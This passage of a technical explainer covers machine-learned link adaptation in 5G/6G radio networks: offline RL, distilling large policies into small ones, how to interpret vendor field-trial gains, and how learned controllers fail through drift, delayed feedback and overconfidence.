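The figures of 8% and 6% come from the paper's comparison of network sizes. The abstract lists "up to 4x and 2x throughput gains" over the specialised policy for bursty and mixed traffic. If the generalised policy is only 8% better than OLLA, it can hardly have four times the specialised policy's throughput, unless the specialised policy is far worse than OLLA. The factors of four and two therefore almost certainly compare the two policies' gains over OLLA.

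The generalised policy lost little performance by training on varied scenarios, since it matched the specialised policy even in the scenarios that the specialised policy was trained for. The specialised policy did worst in unfamiliar conditions. With a single user close to the base station, it failed to identify the channel as excellent and chose settings that were too slow, probably because it was trained only in busy cells.

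Some tests included users moving faster than 108 km/h, the top speed in training, and the mixed-traffic test included chat messages, which did not occur in training. But every test used the same type of receiver, so the results do not show whether training with four types helps with an unfamiliar phone. Training and testing also took place in the same Ericsson simulator, so the comparison is good evidence that a policy can cope with new configurations of a simulated network, but much weaker evidence that it can cope with a real one. Demirel and colleagues suggest training in simulation first, then training further on field data.

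### Learning from logs

Offline RL trains a policy on logged data alone. Each record contains a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Many methods learn a function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, by moving it towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the logged reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in that state. Suppose that in some state OLLA always chose MCS 10, 11 or 12. The neural network still produces a value for MCS 20, but the log contains no data to check it against. If the true value is 0.5 and the network's estimate is 5, the maximum selects that estimate, and training passes the error back to earlier states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, explains that repeating this step can amplify such errors and lead to severe overestimation. An online policy would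 try MCS 20, and its estimate would fall after the block failed.

A cautious rule's logs show that MCS 12 usually worked, which suggests that slower settings would have worked too. They do not show how much faster the base station could have transmitted, which is the most important question, and logging more of the same choices does not help answer it.

The usual remedies keep the new policy close to the logged behaviour. Batch-constrained Q-learning considers only actions that the old policy was reasonably likely to take. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated values of actions with little support in the data. A decision transformer learns to predict the logged action from the recent history and a desired total reward, without estimating values. All three reduce the risk of choosing a setting that the data doesn't support, but they also make it harder to find one much better than those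 in the log.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning and Sequence Modeling for Downlink Link Adaptation* (Peri, Russo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of offline RL methods for link adaptation in Ericsson's simulator. The training data held about 400,000 transmissions from an RL policy that had already learned online.

| Controller | Average user throughput | BLER |
|---|---|---|
| OLLA with a 10% target | 14.76 Mbit/s | 13% |
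| OLLA with a 30% target | 15.51 Mbit/s | 30% |
| The RL policy that produced the logs | 16.02 Mbit/s | 32% |
| A network that simply imitates the logs | 16.10 Mbit/s | 30% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 16.11 Mbit/s | 30% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 16.10 Mbit/s | 30% |
| Decision transformer | 16.07 Mbit/s | 31% |

The three offline methods beat ordinary OLLA by about 9%, but they ran at a BLER of about 30%. Against OLLA with a 30% target, the gain falls to about 4%. Imitation did just as well as offline RL, so offline RL added almost nothing to the behavior already in the logs. The study also used logs from a policy trained on half as much data, but that policy was less than 1% slower, so the effect of poor logs remains untested. Operators today have logs from OLLA, but the study did not train on such logs. Peri and colleagues say that collecting sufficiently varied data without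 harming a live network is an open problem.

Later work has not settled the matter for link adaptation. Tsampazi and colleagues trained an offline policy on over-the-air logs from a 5G testbed and found that it moved away from the scheduler's usual MCS choices. They take this as a sign that learning finds settings that fixed rules miss. But an offline policy that overvalues rarely tried settings would also move away from the usual choices. Distinguishing between these explanations would require running the policy on the testbed, which they leave to future work.

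Results are more encouraging for a slower setting. Alizadeh, Giovanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization*, used offline RL to adjust the signal offset that decides when devices move between two cells. Offline RL did up to 7% better than the standard rule on the same objective. They could also train policies for different objectives from one dataset, which is useful when each new trial takes hours or days.

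Logs for slow settings can also contain few different actions. According to *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (2026), operators often store only summary measurements, taken at intervals or when somebody changes the configuration. If a cell has had the same tilt for a year, its log contains thousands of measurements but only one action.

A base station could deliberately vary its link adaptation a little with little loss of performance, but it can't do the same with tilt. In the first section's example, a faster MCS delivers 780 bits per block on average instead of 900. If the base station tries the faster MCS for 1% of blocks, the cell loses about 0.13% of its throughput, and a link that sends 1,000 blocks a second provides 36,000 informative trials an hour. The base station could exclude users who need very low delay from these trials.

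### Ten microseconds and a few tens of kilobytes

A base station must choose an MCS for every scheduled user in every slot. Khosravi and colleagues, also at Ericsson, report that each choice typically has to take less than ten microseconds, and that the model often cannot be larger than a few tens of kilobytes. Processors in existing base stations are built for repetitive signal processing, often lack hardware for neural networks, and commonly already run at full capacity.

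The generalised policy is much too large for this. Its roughly 340,000 weights occupy about 1.4 megabytes at four bytes each. Each decision needs roughly one multiplication per weight, so finishing in ten microseconds would require about 34 billion multiplications a second. The policy may also have to grow. In a nine-cell version of the steady-load test, Demirel and colleagues got about 30% more throughput from a more complex network that weighs information about each neighbouring cell than from the plain one.

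Newer hardware relaxes the limit. Wang and colleagues ran their controller on base station software that uses a graphics processor, and the complete control loop took less than 500 microseconds. Five hundred microseconds is 50 times Ericsson's limit but still fits into a half-millisecond slot. In the testbed of You and colleagues, 90% of decisions took at most half a millisecond, and the base station reused the previous MCS whenever a decision came late. An operator that upgrades old base stations to 6G through software would still face the stricter limit.

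### Teaching a small network to copy a large one

Policy distillation trains a large network, the teacher, and then trains a small one, the student, to imitate it. Khosravi and colleagues ran a teacher with about 105,000 weights in 1,000 randomised simulations and recorded about 20 million states, each with the teacher's scores for all 28 MCS values.

Training turns the scores into probabilities. For the teacher, the probability of MCS a is

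p(a) = e^(q(a)/T) / Σ e^(q(b)/T)

where q(a) is the score, the sum runs over all 28 settings b, and T is a constant called the temperature. If there were only two settings, with scores of 3.0 and 2.8, a temperature of 1 would give them probabilities of 55% and 45%, while 0.1 would give 88% and 12%. A low temperature therefore emphasises the teacher's first choice. The student's probabilities come from the same formula with T = 1, and training reduces the difference between the two sets.

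The table compares three students with their teacher in simulation. Each cell gives the relative change in throughput, then the relative change in BLER. A BLER change of +6.5% means a rise from, say, 10% to 10.65%.

| Small network | Steady load, ordinary antennas | Steady load, large antenna arrays | Single user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 weights, distilled | +0.04%, +4.7% | −0.02%, +2.4% | −0.21%, +2.1% |
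| 5,000 weights, distilled | +0.14%, +2.3% | +0.15%, 0.0% | +0.02%, −6.6% |
| 3,500 weights, distilled | −0.17%, +6.5% | +0.09%, +4.7% | −0.54%, +6.5% |
| 3,500 weights, trained directly with RL | About −12% in throughput | About −10% in throughput | About −25% in throughput |

The smallest student has a thirtieth of the teacher's weights but almost the same throughput. At four bytes per weight, it takes up 14 kilobytes. A network of the same size trained directly with RL did much worse. It mostly used a few settings around MCS 10 and 16 and rarely went above 19. The teacher beat the conventional rule by 12% on average, so the directly trained network probably had lower throughput than the conventional rule.

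The distilled student is just as small, so the direct network's problem was its training, not its capacity. In RL, the network gets one noisy reward for the MCS it selected, and its own poor choices determine which data it trains on next. A student gets the teacher's scores for all 28 settings in every state, and a policy that already works generates those states. Small networks can still learn directly when the task is easier. Wang and colleagues' policy has only about 5,000 weights and beat OLLA in simulation, but it only corrects a lookup table and did not have to work across such a wide range of cells.

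Khosravi and colleagues also distilled three specialised teachers into one student, whose throughput was 1.0% to 2.8% lower than the teachers'. They suggest this for operators who cannot risk experiments across a live network, because each teacher could learn somewhere less sensitive, such as a private network, a testbed or a drive test in one type of area.

### What the averages can hide

Compression could remove behaviour that matters only in rare situations. Training minimises the total error over 20 million samples. A situation that occurs once in 100,000 samples appears about 200 times, so a small network can handle it badly and barely increase the total error. The test scores may not show the mistake either. If the BLER rises from 10% to 50% for one block in a thousand, the average rises from 10% to 10.04%.

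The smallest student's BLER was up to 6.5% higher than the teacher's in relative terms. If the teacher's BLER is 10%, this could mean that every user has slightly more failures, which hardly matters, or that 1.3% of blocks now fail 60% of the time and the rest are unchanged. Khosravi and colleagues also show that the distribution of throughput across users and the overall mix of MCS choices closely match the teacher's. But two policies can use each MCS equally often and still choose differently in the same state.

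All three tests also included only users who always had data waiting. The generalised policy had its biggest advantage over the specialised one with bursty traffic, so the study did not test the students on the kind of traffic where broad training had helped most.

Demirel and colleagues provide evidence that average gains can hide local losses. One of their smaller networks, with three layers of 256 neurons, beat OLLA on average in all the multi-user tests, by about 7% to 21%. In the single-user test, it fell behind OLLA at some distances from the base station. A version with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers to a standard range, stayed ahead of OLLA at every distance, although its average gains were similar.

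A better test of a student would compare it with its teacher state by state and report the largest disagreements separately for groups such as the first block of a burst, users at the cell edge, very fast users and each type of receiver. Engineers can also add more rare states to the distillation data. The teacher can score any state the simulator produces, so extra examples require only computing time, but the student will copy any mistakes the teacher makes on them.

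## How to read performance gains from live networks

Learned link adaptation already runs in commercial 5G networks. Ericsson offers it as a software feature that runs a neural network on the processors in its existing base stations. Tomás (2026) reports in *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale* that around 15 Ericsson customers had live deployments or trials of AI-RAN in September 2026. AI-RAN is a loose industry term for running learned models in the radio access network. Such trials include real phones, traffic and interference, so they are potentially much better evidence than a simulation. But the companies have mostly reported them in press releases, with a few percentages and little detail about how the gains were measured.

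### Three trials of one feature

Bell Canada and Ericsson announced the first field test in 2025. It ran on Bell's live network, according to Fierce Network's *Bell Canada tests Ericsson's AI-native link adaptation tech*. The companies' announcement, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Ericsson and Bell Canada successfully test AI-native link adaptation*, gives only maximum gains.

In May, Ericsson (2026) reported "large-scale commercial trials" with T-Mobile US on live traffic. SoftBank (2026) followed in August with a trial on its commercial network in Japan. Its announcement is the most useful of the three because it gives both the average and the maximum gain.

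| | Bell Canada, 2025 | T-Mobile US, May 2026 | SoftBank, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Field test on the live network | "Large-scale" trials on live traffic | Several locations on the commercial network |
| Baseline | Not named | "Legacy rule-based methods" | "Conventional technology" |
| Average gain | Not given | Close to 10% in spectral efficiency, possibly an average | About 10% in both throughput and spectral efficiency |
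| Best gain | Up to 20% in throughput, up to 10% in spectral efficiency | Up to 15% in throughput | Up to about 50% in throughput, up to about 25% in spectral efficiency |
| Not disclosed | Number of cells, length of test, any average | Number of cells, average throughput gain, the earlier results used for comparison | Number of locations, length of test, results for robustness and stability |

None of the three announcements gives the traffic load, the BLER, the number of dropped connections or the results for the worst-served users. SoftBank and Ericsson evaluated robustness and stability as well as speed, but they published figures only for throughput and spectral efficiency.

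The missing block error rate (BLER) matters because a controller can raise spectral efficiency by allowing more transmissions to fail, which sometimes lowers throughput, as Demirel and colleagues found in simulation. In SoftBank's trial, at least, throughput and spectral efficiency both rose on average.

SoftBank's average gain is close to the 6–10% that Ericsson's generalised policy achieved in most simulated tests with several users, but neither company says whether the product uses a similar model. Ericsson trained the model for SoftBank on data from a real network and tuned it to predict channel capacity and choose a data rate.

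Tests without live traffic have produced similar percentages. In March, AT&T (2026) announced a gain of up to 20% over rule-based link adaptation, the same maximum as Bell's, but the gain came from a demonstration on the base station software and Intel processors that AT&T plans to use. Telecompaper's *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial* reports another live trial of the feature, in Madrid in July 2026.

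### Averages and best cases

The words "up to" easily get lost when others repeat a figure. The main text of Fierce Network's article on the Bell test gives a spectral efficiency gain of "up to 10%", but the summary at the top gives just "10%".

The maximum gain is a poor guide to the gain at a typical location. If throughput rose by an average of 10% across all of SoftBank's locations, and a tenth of them gained 50%, the rest gained 5.6% on average. If one location in a hundred gained 50%, the rest averaged 9.6%.

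The maximum measured gain also tends to rise with the number of locations tested, even if the controller works equally well in all of them. Suppose the true gain is 10% everywhere, but random changes in traffic and radio conditions give each measurement an error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The maximum would average about 22% in a trial with 5 locations, 29% with 20 and 35% with 100.

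Average gains also need checking, because there are several ways to compute them. Suppose throughput rises from 10 to 15 Mbit/s at one location and from 200 to 210 Mbit/s at another. The average of the two percentage gains, 50% and 5%, is 27.5%, but total throughput rises from 210 to 225 Mbit/s, or only 7.1%. Averaging the percentages weights slow and fast locations equally, while the total mostly reflects locations that were already fast. SoftBank doesn't say which kind of average it used.

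### How load changes the gain

In a busy cell, a small gain in capacity can produce a large gain in throughput per user. In a simple queueing model, downloads arrive at random and the cell divides its capacity equally among those in progress. The average speed of a download is then the cell's capacity minus the traffic that users demand. The table shows the effect of better link adaptation that raises capacity from 100 to 110 Mbit/s.

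| Traffic demanded | Download speed before | Download speed after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 100 Mbit/s | 110 Mbit/s | 10% |
| 50 Mbit/s | 50 Mbit/s | 60 Mbit/s | 20% |
| 80 Mbit/s | 20 Mbit/s | 30 Mbit/s | 50% |

The controller is equally good in all three rows. A company that measured only during the busiest hour could truthfully report a gain of 50%, and one that measured at night could report 10%. Real cells are more complicated, but the model may partly explain why the best throughput gains in these trials exceed the best gains in spectral efficiency. Another possible reason is that the two maxima come from different places.

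Light traffic can also hide a gain, since phones with little to send or receive don't use the extra capacity. Spectral efficiency is therefore better than throughput for comparing controllers, as long as the BLER is reported with it. Throughput at a stated load is closer to what users notice.

### The baseline and the choice of cells

"Conventional technology" could mean OLLA with its default settings, or a rule that Ericsson's engineers have refined for years. For an operator deciding whether to buy the feature, the right baseline is whatever its base stations run now. But that comparison doesn't show whether the gain requires a neural network, because retuning the existing rule or switching to an adaptive one such as SALAD might deliver part of it. In the simulations by Peri and colleagues, raising OLLA's BLER target from 10% to 30% alone increased throughput by 5%.

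Engineers should also tune the learned and conventional methods with equal care. Ericsson tuned its model for the SoftBank trial, and the two companies worked together on parameter design, but they don't mention retuning the conventional method for the same locations.

The choice of locations can also bias the result. SoftBank set the requirements for the trial areas according to their traffic, so its 10% is an average over selected places, and the rest of its network could gain more or less. If an operator picks cells because they performed badly last month, many will improve anyway because some of their problems were temporary. When the same cells are compared before and after the change, the measured gain can also include the effects of holidays, new phones or growing traffic. The KDDI trial has this problem too.

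Random assignment deals with these problems. The operator randomly chooses which cells get the learned controller and compares them with the cells that keep the old rule. It could also switch the controller on and off in each cell at randomly chosen hours, which is practical for link adaptation because the feedback is fast. None of the three announcements mentions random assignment.

Assigning individual phones to the learned controller at random would be less reliable. Phones in a cell share its capacity, so if the controller helps half of them finish their downloads sooner, the other half also speed up. The difference between the two groups would then understate the benefit of giving the controller to everyone.

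### Ericsson's two figures for 60,000 base stations

The largest deployment claim comes from Ericsson's chief technology officer, Erik Ekudden. At an industry event in November 2026, he estimated that about 60,000 nodes were running AI-RAN, with gains of 20–25% from the first models on existing hardware. The trade publication Light Reading also reports 60,000 base stations, but with a gain of around 10% from learned link adaptation. IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* compared the two accounts and found no Ericsson document that reconciles them. Its author used an AI tool for research and drafting but checked the figures against the cited sources.

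Both figures could be correct if they measure different things. The higher one might be a gain in throughput, a best case, or the combined effect of several learned features. In SoftBank's trial, spectral efficiency rose by about 25% at best and about 10% on average, so one feature can yield both numbers. But Ericsson has published nothing showing that this explains the difference.

The lower figure has more support. In March 2026, Ericsson's head of networks, Per Narvinger, said customers were already getting a gain in spectral efficiency of around 10% (RCR Wireless News, *Ericsson plays long game as AI boosts 'mid-cycle' 5G pay-offs*). He cited 10% again in October (Blackman, 2026, *Ready AI-RAN value in custom ASICs, says Ericsson*). The T-Mobile and SoftBank results are also close to 10%. Ericsson is behind all of these figures, so they don't independently confirm each other, but 10%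 is the more sensible figure for planning.

The count of 60,000 nodes is also hard to interpret, because a node can serve several cells and Ericsson has not said how many of the nodes use learned link adaptation all the time. If the nodes belong to the roughly 15 customers that Tomás reported, each customer has about 4,000 on average. This is far more than a trial needs, so at least some operators are probably using the software routinely.

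### Nokia's targets for 2027 and 2028

Nokia's figures are higher, but so far they do not come from live networks. In its press release of 15 July 2026, reproduced in TelecomTV's *The Future of RAN*, Nokia says its platform "has already shown" a gain of more than 20% in spectral efficiency, and forecasts gains of 50% by 2027 and more than 100% by 2028. All three figures are based on internal testing under controlled conditions and on projections from Nokia's product plans, according to TelecomTV's *Nokia spruces up its AI-RAN pitch with spectral efficiency claims*. Nokia expects to start pilot deployments at the end of 2026.

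Nokia announced successful tests with T-Mobile US, SoftBank and the Indonesian operator Indosat in March, but these were functional tests. A functional test checks that the system works, for example that phones can connect and exchange data. It doesn't have to measure any gain over the old system.

Futurum Group's *Nokia's AI-RAN Platform Puts a Number on the Software-Defined RAN Bet* points out that Nokia's targets for 2027 and 2028 are about five to ten times the gain Ericsson has put into commercial use. Nokia executives attribute the gap to algorithms that need more computation, and reject differences in measurement as the cause. Nokia's platform runs on NVIDIA graphics processors, whereas Ericsson's feature runs on hardware already installed. Even so, the comparison is between Nokia's future targets and Ericsson's present results. Nokia's closest figure to a current result, "more than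 20%", comes from controlled tests.

Better link adaptation alone almost certainly cannot double spectral efficiency. Link adaptation chooses a data rate closer to the theoretical maximum for a given SINR, but it doesn't change the SINR. For a single stream at an SINR of 10 dB, doubling that maximum would require raising the SINR to nearly 21 dB. A doubling would have to come mainly from other improvements, such as using many antennas to send different data to several users at the same time on the same frequencies.

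IEEE Techblog reports that a study Nokia commissioned from Chetan Sharma Consulting treats even a 50% gain as a best case, which requires conditions such as a heavily loaded cell with a large antenna array and many users in clearly different directions. A rural cell with three active phones would not meet those conditions. Kirby (2026) argues in *Nokia's AI-RAN strategy needs real-world results, transparent TCO and deep vendor partnerships* that most operators will want data from live deployments before they accept Nokia's claim.

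The figures from Ericsson and Nokia cannot be compared directly because they cover different sets of features, hardware and loads, and combine field measurements with laboratory tests and forecasts.

### How a 10% average can hide 1,200 bad cells

Suppose an operator switches on a learned controller everywhere. In 98% of cells throughput rises by 10.8%, and in the other 2% it falls by 30%. If every cell counts equally, the average change is

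0.98 × 10.8% − 0.02 × 30% ≈ 10%

An operator could correctly announce an average gain of 10% even if people in 2% of its cells had noticeably slower service. In a network of 60,000 base stations with one cell each, that would be 1,200 cells. Most base stations have several cells, so the real number could be higher.

Nothing in the published trials suggests that 2% of cells lost 30%, but the figures don't rule it out. An unusual antenna, a nearby source of interference or a common phone model missing from the training data could cause such a local failure.

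Some other common statistics would not show the problem either. The median gain is 10.8%, slightly above the average. The 5th percentile, the gain that 95% of cells reach or exceed, is also 10.8%, because only 2% of cells got worse. The loss appears only at the 2nd percentile and below. Weighting cells by traffic can hide it further. If the bad cells carry only 0.5% of the network's traffic, their losses lower the gain in total traffic by about 0.2 percentage points. A rollout test on a small number of cells might not include any of the bad ones.

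The most useful extra figures would be the share of cells that got worse and how much the worst of them lost. The operator should measure the same cells again to separate real losses from noise, since random variation alone will make some cells look worse in any one week.

The same problem can occur among users in a single cell, as BLINC's tests on users with poor reception showed. SoftBank and Ericsson describe the feature as a way to stabilise throughput at cell edges and in congested areas. A published figure for the change in throughput among the slowest 5% of users would provide a direct test of that claim.

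Dropped connections should be reported separately because throughput statistics can leave them out. If a phone loses its connection halfway through a download and the analysis includes only completed downloads, the results omit the failure. The average throughput can rise, because dropped connections are often slow.

### The case that the gains hold across wider areas

Ericsson and T-Mobile address the worry about hand-picked sites by reporting that the results of their large-scale trials match those of earlier tests in limited areas. They see this as a sign that the software adapts to different environments. If the early sites had been unusually favourable, the gains should have shrunk as the trial expanded. The companies saw no such drop, which is a better argument for the feature than any single percentage.

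The argument would be stronger if Ericsson had given the earlier results in its announcement and said whether the averages or the maxima match. Matching maxima would be weak evidence, because a maximum depends heavily on how many places were tested. If the averages match, that would be good evidence about typical cells, but the average could stay at 10% while the number of badly affected cells grew in proportion to the size of the trial.

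Results from different operators also support the companies' case. T-Mobile and SoftBank run networks in different countries and on different frequencies, and both report a gain of about 10% in spectral efficiency. The Australian operator Optus, working with Ericsson, has also reported live gains in link adaptation (Blackman, 2026, *AI-RAN gets real*).

All these results come from Ericsson's software on Ericsson's equipment. In the same article, SK Telecom notes that extending such features to networks with several suppliers remains a challenge. Each supplier's base stations measure and schedule differently, so an operator with two suppliers may have to run separate trials and may end up with different controllers on either side of a cell border.

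### How far published research gets

Academic papers usually disclose much more about their methods than press releases do, but very few test a controller in operation. *From Data to Deployment* (Kabeer, Nordin and Lau, 2026) reviews 72 journal articles on data-driven optimisation of mobile networks, published between 2022 and mid-2026, and classifies each by the most realistic setting used to evaluate its method.

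| Most realistic evaluation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Analysis of data after its collection | 45 |
| Replay of recorded data, or emulation | 7 |
| Simulation or synthetic data | 11 |
| Physical experiment | 9 |
| Sustained control of a live network | 0 |

Of the 72 studies, 62 used field data, operator records or a physical testbed. Kabeer and colleagues didn't count access to an operator's records as live testing, because a model can predict past traffic correctly without controlling a network. Some of the data was also old, as 13 studies used the same set of Italian phone records from 2013 and 2014.

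Only four studies took an action and then measured its effect on the network. Six tested their method on a separate site, dataset or platform, and three reported how uncertain their results were. The true counts may be higher, because the reviewers counted only what each article stated explicitly.

The review has its own limits. One person screened the studies, with co-authors checking uncertain cases, and it excludes conference papers, where much work on radio control first appears. The search terms also favoured studies with field measurements, so these probably make up a larger share of the sample than of the literature as a whole.

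The zero in the table also reflects a strict definition. A study counted as sustained live control only if its controller ran in a production network and acted repeatedly without a person making each decision, and if the study monitored the effect on service and documented how the network recovered or returned to its old settings. The three operators' trials ran in production networks, and their controllers chose data rates automatically. But none of the operators' announcements describes a recovery procedure or reports whether the operator ever had to switch the controller off.

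## How a single learned controller fails

A learned controller that did well in a trial can fail later, even if its designers chose a sensible reward and the models in the phone and the base station match. The network may change, feedback may arrive too late, or the measurements may be wrong. Conventional rules have versions of the same problems, so judging a learned controller's reliability means checking whether it fails more often, more severely or less visibly than the rule it replaces.

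### Networks that no longer match the training data

Drift is a change in network conditions, devices or traffic that makes a model's training data unrepresentative. Sometimes the inputs fall outside the range in the training data, as when a concert brings ten times the usual number of phones into a cell. The same inputs can also lead to a different result, since a phone may decode blocks after a software update at an SINR where it used to fail. Drift can also affect a few cells or routes while the network's overall statistics look stable, as *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) points out.

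*LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2021) measured drift in an American operator's data. A later revision extended the data to more than four years and up to 898 4G base stations. The models forecast six daily measures 180 days ahead. They did not control the network, but a controller that relied on such forecasts would inherit their errors. The error in forecasting traffic volume jumped in April 2020, during lockdown, and fell again later that year. It then rose slowly from March 2021 to a peak around January 2022. Every type of model showed the same pattern, and training on a year of data instead of two weeks hardly helped.

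Retraining on the latest two weeks of data reduced the average error for some measures and increased it for others. The table shows each change relative to a model without retraining.

| Retraining | Throughput | Dropped calls | Gaps in voice calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 7 days | −27% | +48% | −0.4% |
| Every 90 days | −19% | +8% | +42% |
| Every 180 days | −15% | −4% | +76% |

Dropped calls and voice gaps come in bursts, so two weeks of data can be a poor guide to the months that follow.

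A planned upgrade can cause drift within minutes. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *RANPilot*, added one cell to a 5G testbed and left the existing models unchanged. For the 8% of traffic that no longer resembled the training data, a model that predicted throughput for video streaming was wrong by more than 10 Mbit/s, and playback stalled often. Many of the errors coincided with changes in radio control, such as possible handovers to the new cell. A second, fault-detection model misclassified ordinary interference from the new cell as an anomaly, and its accuracy was only 30–50%. Continued training took 29 minutes to restore the first model and 20 minutes to restore the second, almost as long as training from scratch. Because the operator knows about such an upgrade in advance, Yu and colleagues also trained models beforehand on emulated data, which cut the recovery time by 85–94%.

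Besides the link adaptation policy that chooses an SINR offset, Wang and colleagues tested one that picks the MCS directly, without the lookup table. The results below compare both policies with OLLA on the simulated channel used in training and on an unfamiliar one with a direct path.

| Controller | Familiar channel: throughput, BLER | Unfamiliar channel: throughput, BLER |
|---|---|---|
| Learned SINR offset | 254 Mbit/s, 9.0% | 165 Mbit/s, 27.0% |
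| Learned MCS choice | 259 Mbit/s, 9.5% | 112 Mbit/s, 52.7% |
| OLLA | 171 Mbit/s, 9.6% | 144 Mbit/s, 9.7% |

The two learned policies performed almost equally on the familiar channel, so a test there would not have shown which was more fragile. On the unfamiliar channel, the offset policy delivered 15% more data than OLLA, but a service that needs a low error rate could not have used it. Wang and colleagues credit the lookup table with keeping the policy's choices sensible. The table does not strictly limit those choices, because the policy can shift the SINR by up to 31 dB, slightly more than the table's whole range. Training a policy on both kinds of channel lowered the BLER to 9.4% when there was a direct path.

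Like OLLA, a learned model can keep adjusting while it runs. In *LightTune* (2026), training during operation cut a BLER predictor's error by 36% on an unfamiliar channel. Rules for slower settings often don't correct themselves like this. An antenna tilt chosen before a new building went up is as outdated as a model trained before the change, and it stays outdated until an engineer changes it.

### Acting on late feedback

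A correction that works well with immediate feedback can make matters worse when feedback is late. Suppose a setting is wrong by x decibels, and at each step the controller subtracts 1.2 times the error it measures. With immediate feedback,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 1.2xₜ = −0.2xₜ

The controller overshoots slightly, but the error shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step. If the measurement is one step old, the equation becomes

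xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 1.2xₜ₋₁

The table follows an error of 1 dB that appears suddenly at step 0.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 1 | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One step late | 1 | 1 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −1.16 | 0.52 | 1.91 | 1.29 | −1.01 | −2.55 |

At step 2 the late controller has nearly removed the error, but it still reacts to the full 1 dB it measured a step earlier, so it pushes the setting far past the target. The swings grow by a factor of √1.2, or about 10%, per step, and each full swing takes nearly six steps. The error dies away only if the multiplier is below 1 with one step of delay, or below about 0.28 with five, and a multiplier that small makes the controller much slower to correct real changes.

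In network measurements, this failure appears as a regular swing in the MCS, transmit power or load, with a period several times the feedback delay and no matching swing in traffic. *Digital Twin-assisted belief-state reinforcement learning for latency-robust ISAC in 6G networks* (2026) warns that late measurements can destabilise beam and power control when conditions change faster than the control loop. How strongly a neural network reacts to an error depends on all its inputs, so engineers have no single multiplier to lower and have to test the controller with realistic delays.

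Late feedback also interferes with training. If the reward for an action arrives three steps later, an RL algorithm that ignores the delay credits whichever action came just before the reward. In *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for O-RAN Control under Stochastic Reward Feedback*, Wu, Farooq and colleagues (2026) cut a device's share of the spectrum to zero on an Open RAN testbed, and its data rate fell only some time later. They then fitted a model to measured delays and used it in a simulation where RL controllers divided bandwidth and computing capacity among several devices.

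Their remedy is a small neural network that predicts each delay, so that training can match the reward to the action that probably caused it. This reduced violations of the latency limits by up to 25% compared with the same algorithms without the correction. However, the predictor learns from the true past delays, which a live radio network would have to measure somehow. The problem is easier in link adaptation because every acknowledgement belongs to a known block. You et al. realign their training data to allow for late acknowledgements.

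Late feedback makes OLLA overshoot too, but its swings stay limited because its steps have a fixed size. An engineer can use a short formula to calculate in advance how large the swings will be for a given delay. A learned controller can respond better to late feedback, but no formula that simple gives its worst case.

### Wrong but confident

A model that chooses among 64 beams always picks one, even if its input looks like nothing in the training data. Unless its designers add a way to recognise unfamiliar inputs, it cannot flag them or decline to choose. It may attach a probability to each beam, but those probabilities also depend on the training data.

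A neural network trained to estimate pedestrians' channels keeps producing estimates in a fast car, but nothing in its output indicates that they have become worse. Ali, Nasir and da Costa (2026) call this "silent degradation" in *Cognitive Digital Twins for Self-Aware Channel Estimation*. The receiver cannot calculate the error because it would need the true channel, which is what it is trying to estimate. Link adaptation is less prone to this problem because a bad MCS produces a failure notice within milliseconds.

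A model is well calibrated if it assigns high confidence to decisions that are likely to be right and low confidence to those likely to be wrong, as Cohen, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction*, define it. Among transmissions to which it gives a 1% chance of failure, about one in a hundred should fail. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

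ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. If half of the predictions have 90% confidence but only 80% of those are right, and the other half are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is 5%.

In *Learning During Detection* (2026), the expected calibration error (ECE) of a simulated neural receiver rose from 0.14% to 3.27% when reflections began to arrive over a much longer period than in training. The receiver estimates how likely each bit is to be a 1 and passes the estimate to the error-correcting decoder as a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the odds. After the change, these ratios were about 50% too large. For example, a ratio of 3 implies a 5% chance that the bit is wrong, but the corrected ratio would be about 2, which implies a chance of about 12%. The decoder gives more weight to bits that the receiver marks as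 certain, so errors are harder to correct when the receiver is confident in them.

Models aren't always overconfident. *Confidence-Guided Adaptive Beam Selection for Vision-Aided Beam Tracking in mmWave Systems* (2026) tested a beam predictor that uses camera images, without deliberately changing the surroundings. The predictor was slightly underconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.55%. The base station used the model's confidence to decide how many of the 64 beams to measure, and correcting the confidence reduced the average number measured from 2.98 to 2.79. With an overconfident model, the base station would have measured too few beams and sometimes missed the best one.

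Recalibrating the predicted probabilities has limits. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (Raina, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that predicts whether a channel will support a requested data rate. It proves that recalibrating the model's output cannot lower the minimum achievable failure rate, because recalibration adds no information about the channel. If the model gives a 5% risk both to channels that fail 1% of the time and to channels that fail 9% of the time, adjusting the 5% cannot separate them. Recalibration also needs examples from current conditions, which are scarce just after conditions change.

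A conventional rule doesn't detect unfamiliar conditions either. OLLA uses the same lookup table on every channel, but its offset compensates for errors in the table as soon as acknowledgements arrive. The simplest conventional channel estimate is the received pilot divided by the known one. It is noisier than a good neural network's estimate, but it has no training data to become outdated.

### Faulty and dishonest reports

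Base stations rely on reports from devices for much of their information about the downlink. A report can be wrong because of a hardware fault or a software bug, or because somebody has modified the device to gain an advantage. Authentication confirms which subscriber is connected, and integrity protection can show that nobody altered a message in transit, but neither can show that the measurement was correct.

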